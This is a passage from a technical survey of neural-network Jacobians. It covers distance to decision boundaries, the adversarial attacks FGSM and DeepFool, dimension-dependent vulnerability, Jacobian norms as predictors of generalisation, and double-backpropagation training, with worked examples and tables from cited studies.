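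With more than two classes, the calculation has to include every competing class, because the nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. If a class's score is 3 below the top score and the difference between their Jacobian rows has length 9.43, the boundary is 0.318 away. If another class's score is 4 below the top score but the row difference has length 20, its boundary is 0.2 away.

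This distance avoids two problems with the raw norm of J. Doubling W₂ doubles the Frobenius norm, but it also doubles the margin, so the distance stays at 0.318. Adding 10x₁ to both logits raises the Frobenius norm to 18.2 but does not change the row difference.

In a ReLU network without biases, the size of J cancels out of the distance. Because J(x)x = f(x), the gap equals w·x and the distance is w·x/‖w‖. This is the length of x times the cosine of the angle between x and w. In the example, x has length 1.414 and the angle is 77 degrees, which again gives 0.318. If w pointed in the same direction as x, the distance would be 1.414.

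Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, prove a condition for maximum local robustness in networks with biases. They define local robustness as the distance from an input x to the linearised classifier's decision boundary, and they limit how much of that distance can come from the biases. Under this limit, a classifier is as robust as possible at x when every row of its Jacobian J is a multiple of x.

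If the network is not linear over the whole distance, the estimate may be too large or too small. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019), Hein and Andriushchenko turned it into a guarantee in 2017. Their bound divides the gap by the largest dual norm of the row difference within a ball around x. In the example, with a disc of radius 0.5, the largest row difference is (10, −6), from the neighbouring region, so the guaranteed distance is 3/11.66 ≈ 0.257. A disc of radius 0.4 stays inside one region and gives the exact value, 0.318.

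### Two attacks built on the linear picture

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the ∞-norm argument to the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaces the loss with its linear approximation at x and finds the perturbation that increases this approximation most when no entry of x may change by more than ε. Each entry of that perturbation is ε times the sign of the corresponding entry of the loss gradient with respect to x, which takes one backward pass to compute.

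With two classes, the loss gradient points opposite to the row difference, so FGSM takes the best step under an ∞-norm limit. In the example with ε = 0.25, it moves x to (0.75, 1.25), where the logits are 2.25 and 2, and the prediction switches to class 1. With more classes, the loss gradient is the sum of p_k(J_k − J_c) over all rivals k, where c is now the correct class. FGSM then follows a probability-weighted mixture of the directions towards the rivals, which may not be the shortest way to any of them.

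The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is exact for logistic regression, a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, with pixels running from 0 to 1. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also tested a maxout network, in which each hidden unit takes the largest of several linear functions, on all ten digits. Under the same attack, it misclassified 89.4% of the images.

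Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. But a successful attack shows only that the gradient at x points in a useful direction. The network can still be quite nonlinear between x and the perturbed input. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found that the gradient changed by more than 250% on average between an image and its FGSM version.

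DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), allows for this bending by repeating the distance calculation:

1. Compute the logits and the rows of J at the current point.
2. For each rival class, divide the gap by the dual norm of the row difference.
3. Step to the boundary of the rival with the smallest result.
4. Repeat until the prediction changes.

The first step often lands exactly on the boundary, so the method lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. In the example, one step is enough. DeepFool needs a backward pass for every class at every step, so it takes more computation than FGSM. It may also miss the shortest perturbation, but the length of any perturbation that changes the prediction is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

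On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the 2-norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's 2-norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the figures were 20% and 100%. Part of this difference comes from how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the methods. They measured perturbations in the 2-norm, while FGSM limits the ∞-norm, and they gave FGSM one ε for the whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool could use a different perturbation size for each image.

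### Random noise and the worst direction

Random noise of the same length does far less damage than either attack. If u is a random unit vector in d dimensions, its dot product with the row difference w has mean zero and mean square ‖w‖²/d. A typical random step therefore changes the gap about √d times less than an equally long step along w, so it has to be about √d times longer to reach the boundary.

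For an MNIST classifier, √d is 28. Suppose random noise is ten times as long as the shortest adversarial step. In the linear picture with two classes, the noise crosses the boundary only if its component along that step is at least 2.8 standard deviations above average, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

For all the logits together, the worst-case stretch (the spectral norm) is between √(d/C) and √d times the typical stretch (the Frobenius norm divided by √d), where C is the number of classes. The ratio is √(d/C) when all C singular values are equal and √d when only one is nonzero.

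| Network | Inputs | Classes | Smallest ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 8.9 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 17.5 | 55 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 12.3 | 388 |

An image network can therefore pass every test with random noise and still have a boundary very close by.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, also consider attackers between these extremes, who can choose the worst direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. They prove that, for a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary within that subspace is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times the unrestricted distance, because projecting w onto the subspace multiplies its length by about √(m/d).

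Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are flat enough. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. Their proof requires this radius to be at least 5d/m times the adversarial distance, which is nearly 4,000 times for purely random noise on MNIST, where m = 1. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Because curvature is hard to estimate, they support the condition with plots of boundary cross-sections.

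The formula closely matches real networks. For an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions, it predicts a distance 10 times the unrestricted one. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11 times. Restricting an attacker to a small random part of the input space therefore gives limited protection. On ImageNet, 1% of the dimensions is still about 1,500 directions, and a tiny perturbation may still be invisible when made ten times larger.

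Removing the sensitive directions from an attack weakens it much more than removing random ones. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, compute a small set of sensitive directions for each MNIST image from the network's weights and hidden values. Their attacks used only perturbations small enough for the network to be nearly linear, and succeeded on 28.01% of images. Removing each perturbation's component in the sensitive directions cut this to 9.20%, while removing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

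Training on random noise is also a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two maxout networks on noisy images, one with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel and one with uniform noise of up to ε. FGSM still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of images, about as often as it fooled the network trained without noise. The noise's dot product with any fixed vector is zero on average, so the noise is seldom close to the worst-case perturbation.

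### Why larger images make networks more vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs. If a linear unit has d weights of average size m and an attacker changes each input by ε, the output can move by εmd. This would be proportional to d if m were fixed, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as d grows, in proportion to 1/√d. The output then moves in proportion to ε√d.

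The argument for whole networks starts from the lemma that, to first order, the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. In the example with class 2 correct, the loss gradient is (−0.379, 0.237), with 1-norm 0.617. The lemma therefore predicts that changing each input by up to 0.1 can raise the loss by 0.062.

The actual increase is 0.119, almost twice the predicted amount. The logits change exactly as J predicts, but the cross-entropy loss gets steeper as the network becomes less confident. With changes of 0.01, the lemma's prediction of 0.0062 is much closer to the actual increase of 0.0066. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a similar effect in trained networks, where the loss gradient at the original images was on average half as large as the gradient around them.

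The lemma also connects adversarial training with regularisation. One-step adversarial augmentation trains on the average of the loss at the original image and the loss after a one-step attack of size ε. By the lemma, the attack raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient, so the average is the original loss plus ε/2 times that norm. To first order, training on FGSM images is therefore the same as penalising the 1-norm of the loss gradient, and training on the corresponding 2-norm attacks is the same as penalising its 2-norm. Drucker and LeCun proposed the 2-norm penalty in 1991 under the name double backpropagation.

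Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then prove that the √d growth holds for almost any feedforward ReLU network at initialisation. Each entry of J is a sum over paths from an input to a logit. Because the weights have random signs, the product of two different paths averages to zero, so the mean square of the entry is the number of paths times the mean square of one path.

In the digit classifier with layers of 784, 256, 256 and 10, each pixel has 256 × 256 paths to each logit. A weight into a unit with n inputs has variance 2/n, and the unit is on half the time, so each step contributes a factor of 1/n to the path's mean square. (The logits have no ReLU, which changes only a constant.) The mean square of one path is then 1/(784 · 256 · 256). Multiplying by the number of paths cancels the hidden widths and leaves 1/784, so a typical entry of J has size 1/√784.

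In general, a row of J has d entries of typical size 1/√d, so its 2-norm does not depend on d, but its 1-norm grows as √d. The change in output an attack can cause by changing every pixel by a fixed ε therefore also grows as √d. The same is true of 2-norm attacks if their maximum length grows as √d, which keeps the change per pixel constant.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Half the hidden units are on, independently of the weights.
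- The units form layers, and no path visits a layer twice.
- The weights average zero and have variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. They are uncorrelated within a unit and independent between layers.
- Every input reaches the logits through the same mix of layer widths. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly, and convolutional ones nearly do, except at the edges of the image.

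Standard initialisation is designed to satisfy the assumptions about weights, but the weights no longer satisfy them after training. The proof does not cover residual networks or average pooling, though a separate theorem predicts that average pooling reduces the gradient. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks with max pooling or strided convolutions, but their gradients after training were about ten times larger than predicted.

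Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the √d growth persists after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. On test images, the average 1-norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, which is eight times larger at 256 pixels per edge than at 32. Adversarial vulnerability grew with the gradient norm, while accuracy stayed the same.

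Training against PGD (projected gradient descent) weakened this growth. PGD is an attack that repeats small gradient steps, much like power iteration on J. Strong enough training eliminated the growth, but accuracy began to fall at about that point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found similar results on a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, which they shrank instead of enlarging.

A separate experiment at the original size compared six training methods, including gradient penalties and several kinds of adversarial training, each at many strengths. The average norm of a network's loss gradient almost determined how often PGD could change its predictions, regardless of the training method. Penalising the gradient and training on the matching one-step attack gave nearly identical curves, as the lemma implies.

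These results are strong evidence for the first-order account, but only for small attacks and similar networks. All the networks in the comparison of methods had the same architecture, and the attacks changed pixels by at most 0.5% of their range. In the image-size experiment, the limit was 0.08%, a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the attacked image in that format could erase the perturbation.

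After about 50 passes through the data, the average gradient norm kept falling on the training images and no longer depended on image size, even without regularisation. On the test images, it rose during training and scaled with image size as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, gradients tend to return to their large initial values.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the loss gradient shrinks on training images as the network becomes confident about them, even if J stays the same. Measuring the logit Jacobian on both training and test images would separate this effect from changes in J. The rise on test images probably reflects more than confidence, because PGD also changed more of the predictions there as training went on. In either case, measurements on training images would make a network look more robust than it is.

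### Attacks on a few inputs

Some attackers can change only a few inputs, but by a large amount, as when someone tampers with one sensor out of a hundred. Vulnerability to such an attack depends on how the sensitivity is spread over the columns of J. The norm of column i is the distance the output moves per unit change in input i. In the example, the column norms are √40 ≈ 6.32 and √13 ≈ 3.61. An attacker can reach the decision boundary by changing x₁ alone by 0.375 or x₂ alone by 0.6.

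*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied adversarial attacks on networks that replace a physical simulation of a heat exchanger. Each network takes 102 inputs (the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall) and predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. The study compared four designs, all with test errors of 1.3% to 1.5%. The attacker could replace a few inputs with any values within one standard deviation of the training average. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted field by more than 30%.

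To measure how evenly sensitivity is spread across the inputs, Roy and colleagues define an effective perturbation dimension, (Σs_i)²/Σs_i², where s_i is the norm of column i. It equals 1 if the network is sensitive to only one input and 102 if it is equally sensitive to all 102 inputs. For the worked example, it is 9.93²/53 ≈ 1.86 out of a possible 2. They prove that the largest column norm is at least the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of this dimension, so a low value guarantees that at least one input has a large share of the total effect.

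The Frobenius norms in the table are calculated from the two columns before them. They are approximate because those columns are averages over test inputs. The last three columns give the attack's success rate for each number of changed inputs.

| Network | Effective dimension | Mean column norm | Frobenius norm | 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
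| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.32 | 0.0022 | 0.040 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.93 | 0.0023 | 0.042 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

Three of the networks have almost the same Frobenius norm, yet attacks on three inputs succeeded 94.5% of the time against one and 13.1% against another. (An appendix lists the mean column norms as if they were the Frobenius norms. If the appendix is right, the Frobenius norms differ by a factor of eight, but the two networks with the largest norms are still much less vulnerable to three-input attacks than S-DeepONet.) The two networks with concentrated sensitivity were the most vulnerable to single-input attacks.

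Concentration alone does not predict the results either. POD-DeepONet has the most concentrated sensitivity, but changing more inputs hardly helped the attacker, because nearly all its sensitivity is to the inlet conditions and changing the other inputs has little effect. Roy and colleagues also note that this network builds every output from 32 fixed patterns, which they think limits the possible error. S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat-flux values in sequence, and its output depends most on the ends of the sequence. The attack search used no derivatives, yet the heat-flux values it chose for S-DeepONet matched the column norms with a correlation of 0.99.

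Random changes to the same number of inputs rarely worked. When three inputs of S-DeepONet were changed, random changes succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the search. The study covers only one physical problem and four networks, so the explanations for individual designs are tentative. But the comparison shows that column norms can reveal a weakness that the Frobenius norm misses.

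### Explanations that blame the data

Other theories trace adversarial examples to the geometry of the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe work by Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Shafahi and colleagues (2019) showing that robustness is harder to achieve in higher dimensions. These results assume the data are spread fairly evenly, for instance over concentric spheres or with a bounded density that covers the whole space.

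Suppose the data are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. At least half of all points are then within about 2.33/√784 ≈ 0.083 of an error, however the errors are arranged. The worst case for reaching an error is when the errors form a single cap. This bound depends only on the error rate, so changing the network's Jacobian cannot avoid it without also reducing the errors.

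Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images are not spread out like this. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so larger images should make classification easier, if anything. Their enlarged CIFAR-10 images are a good test of this because copying pixels adds no information. A network could keep the 1-norm of its gradient the same at every size by averaging each block of copies. The trained networks did not do this, and their vulnerability grew with image size, so the data cannot explain the growth.

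The experiment does less to explain why networks are vulnerable at the original 32 pixels. Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, but reducing vulnerability further still lowered accuracy. This tradeoff could be due to the data, the architecture or too few training examples, and these experiments do not show which.

The data also help determine the Jacobian, so the two kinds of explanation overlap. Walker and colleagues trained networks on a subset of MNIST and measured how closely the most sensitive input direction at each training image aligned with the image itself. According to their theorem, networks are most robust when the two align. The alignment weakened as they added more altered copies of the images to the training data. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the alignment was stronger in larger networks.

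A large Jacobian is sometimes correct. Roy and colleagues prove that if a network closely matches both the outputs and the derivatives of a physical system, it must be about as sensitive as that system. This follows almost directly from the assumption about derivatives, but it matters for simulations, where a network less sensitive than the real system would be less accurate. It does not justify an image classifier changing its answer after an invisible perturbation, since the correct label has not changed.

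The evidence supports using the Jacobian's size to predict how vulnerable an image classifier is to small attacks, especially when comparing networks of the same design. It also shows that vulnerability grows with image size because of the networks and how people train them. It is still unclear how much of the remaining vulnerability a better network trained on the same data could remove.

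## Jacobian norm and accuracy on unseen data

A network's sensitivity also matters when nobody is attacking it. A new photograph of a cat always differs a little from the training photographs, and a network whose output changes slowly between them will probably give them the same label. The size of the Jacobian might therefore predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

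### Thousands of networks compared

Novak and colleagues ran the first large test of this idea. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes). The networks had 2 to 65 layers and widths of 1 to 65,536 units, and each used one of five nonlinear functions and one of five optimisers. The main CIFAR-10 comparison covers 2,160 networks that reached 100% training accuracy, so differences in the gap come only from test accuracy. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian over the test images.

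Networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The same was true on CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the MNIST format. Other measures were worse at predicting the gap. Training loss did not correlate with it. Favoring networks with fewer parameters would have been misleading, since the best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. The number of linear regions along a path did not work for comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

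Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. The gap and the norm were both smaller with:

- true labels instead of random ones
- augmented training images, which they shifted and flipped at random
- ReLU instead of a hard sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1
- small batches instead of the whole training set at each step

The ReLU result is surprising because one might expect a function with a capped output to be less sensitive. Few of the networks trained with augmentation reached 100% training accuracy, which could by itself have narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, but their test accuracy was also higher.

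Sensitivity was lower near the training data than elsewhere. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer MNIST network 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses through three training digits. The norm dropped sharply near each digit and was lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. Along random ellipses far from the data, it stayed uniform. Part of the drop may only reflect confidence, because a network is usually most confident on training images and softmax shrinks the Jacobian when confidence is high. But there were also fewer boundaries between linear regions near the digits, and softmax doesn't affect those boundaries.

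### How confidence enters the norm

With two classes, the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian is

√2 · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖

where p is the probability of either class and w is the difference between the rows of the logit Jacobian. In the worked example this is √2 · 0.0452 · 9.43 ≈ 0.60. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as the network becomes certain. The average over a test set therefore rises with the share of images on which the network is unsure, as well as with the sensitivity of its logits. Unsure networks tend to make more mistakes, which is probably why this version predicted accuracy better than the logit Jacobian did.

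The logit norm also depends on how far training went. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Scaling up the logits raises the logit norm and lowers the probability norm without changing any prediction, as in the earlier example of doubling W₂.

The formula also explains why some misclassified images have tiny norms. In the example, the cross-entropy loss is 0.049 if class 2 is correct and 3.05 if class 1 is correct, but the norm is 0.60 either way because it does not depend on the label. If class 1 is correct, doubling W₂ makes the network more confident in the wrong class, so the loss rises to 6.0 while the norm falls to 0.066.

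For C classes, Novak and colleagues estimate that the length of the correct class's row in the probability Jacobian lies between √(C/(C − 1)) and √2 times

√M · p(1 − p)

where p is now the probability of the correct class and M is the mean squared length of a row of the logit Jacobian. The derivation treats the logit rows as equally long and leaves out the products between different rows, as if they were perpendicular. For the example, it gives 0.33 instead of the true 0.43, because the two rows point in partly opposite directions.

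The images with the largest measured Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. A large norm at a single image therefore suggests that the network may have misclassified it, but a small norm does not show that the classification is right.

### A bound on the generalisation gap

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason to expect the correlation. They start with the distance from a training image to the decision boundary. If the network's output vector moves by a length s, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·s. The distance is therefore at least the margin divided by √2 times the largest spectral norm of J within that distance. (The paper multiplies the margin by √2 instead of dividing by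 it. In the worked example, that would give 0.61, although the boundary is only 0.318 away.)

They also give weaker versions of the bound, which replace the local norm with something larger. With the √2 corrected, the example gives:

| Norm used | Value | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spectral norm of J within the distance | 7 | 0.303 |
| Largest spectral norm of J anywhere | 8.68 | 0.244 |
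| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 9.49 | 0.224 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | 14.8 | 0.143 |

Now suppose every training image is correctly classified and at least γ from the boundary. Cover the space of possible images with N balls of radius γ/2. If a new image shares a ball and a class with a training image, the two are at most γ apart, so the network labels the new one correctly. Errors can occur only in combinations of ball and class that contain no training image. With C classes and m training images, the generalisation gap is, with probability at least 1 − q, at most

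√(2 ln 2 · C · N / m) + √(2 ln(1/q) / m)

Neither the network's depth nor its width appears in this formula. The Jacobian affects the formula through γ, which determines N. If the images lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, N is at most (2A/γ)^k, where the constant A describes the surface. Halving the Jacobian while keeping the margin fixed doubles the guaranteed distance γ, which divides the first term by 2^(k/2).

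The argument assumes that training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution. Because γ has to hold for every training image, a single image near the decision boundary can make the bound useless.

The theory explains why a smaller Jacobian should help, but the bound is far too loose to show how much, even under favourable assumptions. If k is only 10 and 2A/γ is 10, then N is ten billion. For ten classes and MNIST's 60,000 training images, this makes the first term about 1,500, but the gap can never exceed 1.

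The versions based on layer norms are much worse for deep networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the product of layer norms in ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier with 50 layers, was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest Jacobian norm they measured. They also searched for larger Jacobians in the smaller ResNet18 by blending the 1,000 images with the highest norms, but this raised the norms by less than a factor of two. The measured values are therefore probably much closer to the true maximum than the product is.

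Sokolić and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST with 5,000 training images and networks of two to five layers. Deeper and wider networks were more accurate on test images. The largest spectral norm on the training images fell with depth and width, as the local version of the bound would suggest. But the largest norm on the test images rose with depth, so the version of the bound that uses the largest norm anywhere would wrongly predict a wider gap for deeper networks. These were probability Jacobians, and the deeper networks assigned almost all the probability to one class for every training image, which may explain part of the fall.

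MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, prove a bound that needs no margin. If every possible input is within a distance r of a training input, and the network matches the true function at all the training inputs, then the two differ at a new input by at most r times the sum of their Lipschitz constants. They estimate the network's Lipschitz constant from its largest Jacobian norm on the training data, plus a term for how much J varies nearby.

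The distance r shrinks very slowly as the number of examples grows. For ten-dimensional data, halving r takes more than 1,000 times as many examples. MacDonald and colleagues did not evaluate their bound numerically, and they knew of no work on measuring the variation term.

### Geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define geometric complexity as the average squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over a dataset. Unlike Novak and colleagues, they use logits instead of probabilities and average over the training set. In the worked example, the squared norms at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 1) are 53, 53 and 30, so the geometric complexity over these three points is 45.3. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) combines geometric complexity with the margin to bound the generalisation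 gap.

The usual training loss contains no penalty on J, but Dherin and colleagues argue that training can still keep J small. Dherin, Munn and Barrett had made an earlier version of the argument in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021). It starts from the fact that gradient descent takes steps of a finite size h, so it does not follow the slope of the loss L exactly. It stays closer to the slope of a modified loss,

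L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. The extra term favours weights at which the loss is less steep. This puts pressure on the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, provided that the contributions of different images and classes do not largely cancel in ∇L.

Small weight derivatives in turn limit the input derivatives. The backward pass computes both from the same vector g, the derivative of a logit with respect to the first layer's pre-activations. The derivatives with respect to W₁ have a combined length of ‖g‖·‖x‖. The matching row of J is gW₁, whose length is at most ‖g‖ times the spectral norm of W₁. For the class-2 logit in the example, g is (0, 2, 0) and the weight derivatives have length 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The length of the row of J is therefore at most 2.83 · √15/√2 ≈ 7.75, and its actual value is 6.32.

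Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, prove this inequality for averages over a dataset. Dherin and colleagues prove a version that uses every layer. In both versions the bound on J loosens as the weights grow, so training is not guaranteed to keep J small.

If the argument is right, larger steps and smaller batches should both lower geometric complexity. Dherin and colleagues found that they did when training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. All the networks reached zero training loss, and those with lower geometric complexity were more accurate on test images. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also lowered geometric complexity. In a network with a single linear layer, J is the weight matrix, so weight decay penalises geometric complexity directly.

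Training cannot shrink J indefinitely, because the network's outputs must still differ between classes. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart and the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class for each, its probability vector changes by √2 between them. The spectral norm of the probability Jacobian must therefore reach at least √2/D somewhere on the straight line between the images. MacDonald and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for the largest norm on the training set.

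The norm usually rises during training. On MNIST1D, a simplified one-dimensional version of MNIST, Khromov and Singh saw the largest norm on the training set grow 63-fold in a network of width 256 and 40-fold in one of width 65,536. It also grew in ResNet50 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet. An untrained network can have a very small Jacobian norm and do no better than guessing, so the norm is useful for comparing accuracy only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

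### Does a smaller Jacobian improve accuracy?

A setting such as depth or learning rate can change both the Jacobian norm and the accuracy, so the two can correlate even if neither affects the other. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest to predict how well a trained network generalises, and identifies this as a central problem. The contest scored each measure by how much information it gave about the generalisation error once the settings were known.

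Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, tried several measures related to the Jacobian and came fifth in the contest. One is the relative change in the output when noise is added to the input. For small noise, it is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of J divided by the squared length of the logits. Another is the first-order distance to the decision boundary. A third combines the margin with Jacobians taken with respect to hidden layers. Over eight tasks, each with its own dataset and set of networks, their scores were:

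| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Relative output change under input noise | 0.07 | 11.07 |
| First-order distance to the boundary | 0.62 | 9.37 |
| Margin and hidden-layer Jacobians | 0.15 | 18.23 |

The same measure could be informative on one task and nearly useless on another. Even in Novak and colleagues' paired comparisons, which hold all but one setting fixed, the setting that varies could affect accuracy in ways unrelated to the Jacobian.

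A more direct test is to change J on purpose. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images with a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm:

| Penalty strength | Squared norm | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 100% | 89.5% | 10.5 points |
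| 0.01 | 10.3 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 points |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 99.4% | 93.6% | 5.8 points |

The weaker penalty cut the squared norm by a factor of 124 and raised test accuracy by 3.8 points. The stronger one raised test accuracy by only another 0.3 points, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed further mostly because training accuracy fell. Wu and Li point out that the network without a penalty generalised fairly well despite its large Jacobian.

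This is good evidence that penalising J can improve accuracy when training data are scarce, but it does not prove that lower sensitivity is the reason. In a ReLU network without biases, J(x)x equals the logits, so a penalty on J also keeps the logits small and makes the network less confident. A comparison with a penalty on the logits alone would help separate the two effects.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

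Novak and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, but later studies found similar correlations in other designs. Several used double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as networks get wider, rises to a peak near the width at which they can first fit every training label, and then falls again.

Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks and ResNets of many widths, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. They measured the root mean square of the spectral norm of J over the training images. This value rose and fell with the test error, peaking near the width at which the network could just fit the training data. Dherin and colleagues saw geometric complexity follow the same pattern in ResNet18. Their plot of test loss against geometric complexity was U-shaped, so test loss was also high when complexity was very low.

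There is less evidence for transformers. Gamba and colleagues found the same pattern in vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and report similar observations for machine translation. These experiments vary the size of one design at a time, so they do not show that the norm can rank transformers of different designs. They also do not cover large language models.

MacDonald and colleagues compared the Jacobian norm with sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which many researchers have linked to generalisation. They trained ResNet18 and VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Jacobian norm correlated better than sharpness with the generalisation gap, which they measured in loss instead of accuracy. For example, ResNet18 trained without weight decay finished with almost no sharpness but a relatively large Jacobian norm and a wide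 gap.

At the highest learning rate, the correlation reversed for ResNet18 but not for VGG11. Larger batches lowered ResNet18's Jacobian norm but widened the gap, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that J varied more between training images in these ResNets, so its size at the images understated the network's sensitivity. The correlation also weakened under heavy augmentation, probably because they measured J only on the original images, which made up a smaller part of the augmented training data. Dropout can also be an exception, since it has raised both accuracy and the Jacobian norm on CIFAR-10.

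Studies also disagree about the effect of wrong labels. Novak and colleagues found that random labels increase the norm, while Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity falls as the share of noisy labels rises. The difference may depend on whether the network memorises the labels. The networks that Novak and colleagues compared had fitted every random label, which forces the output to change sharply between similar images. A network that does not fit the noise can make less confident predictions, which need only small logits and a small logit Jacobian.

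## Training with a Jacobian penalty

Wu and Li made the Jacobian smaller by adding its squared norm to the training loss. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced a similar method decades earlier in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991). They added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual loss, so that small changes in the input would change the output less. They wanted better accuracy on unseen characters, not protection against attackers. They called the method double backpropagation and used that name in the title of the journal version, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992).

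With the squared Frobenius norm as the penalty, training minimises

loss + (λ/2)·‖J(x)‖_F²

averaged over the images in a batch. The number λ is the penalty weight. A larger λ gives a smaller Jacobian at the price of a higher loss.

### Differentiating the backward pass

Training reduces the penalty using its derivative with respect to the weights. A backward pass computes J through a series of multiplications by weights and slopes. A program can record those multiplications and backpropagate through them, just as it does for the forward pass. Flake and Pearlmutter (1999) gave a general algorithm for this in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, and automatic differentiation libraries now do it without special code.

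The result has a short formula in a ReLU network. Pick a layer l and write J = A·W_l·B, where A is the derivative of the logits with respect to the layer's pre-activations and B is the derivative of the layer's input with respect to x. The gradient of ½‖J‖_F² with respect to W_l is then

AᵀJBᵀ

Sokolić and colleagues derive the same gradient one row of J at a time, but their printed formula omits the factor Bᵀ. For smooth nonlinear functions, the gradient has another term, because changing the weights also changes the functions' slopes.

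Hoffman and colleagues use a single random projection per image to estimate the squared norm. Their training step is:

1. Run the network forward on a batch and compute the ordinary loss.
2. For each image, draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class.
3. Run a backward pass from v to the inputs to get vJ, and record its operations.
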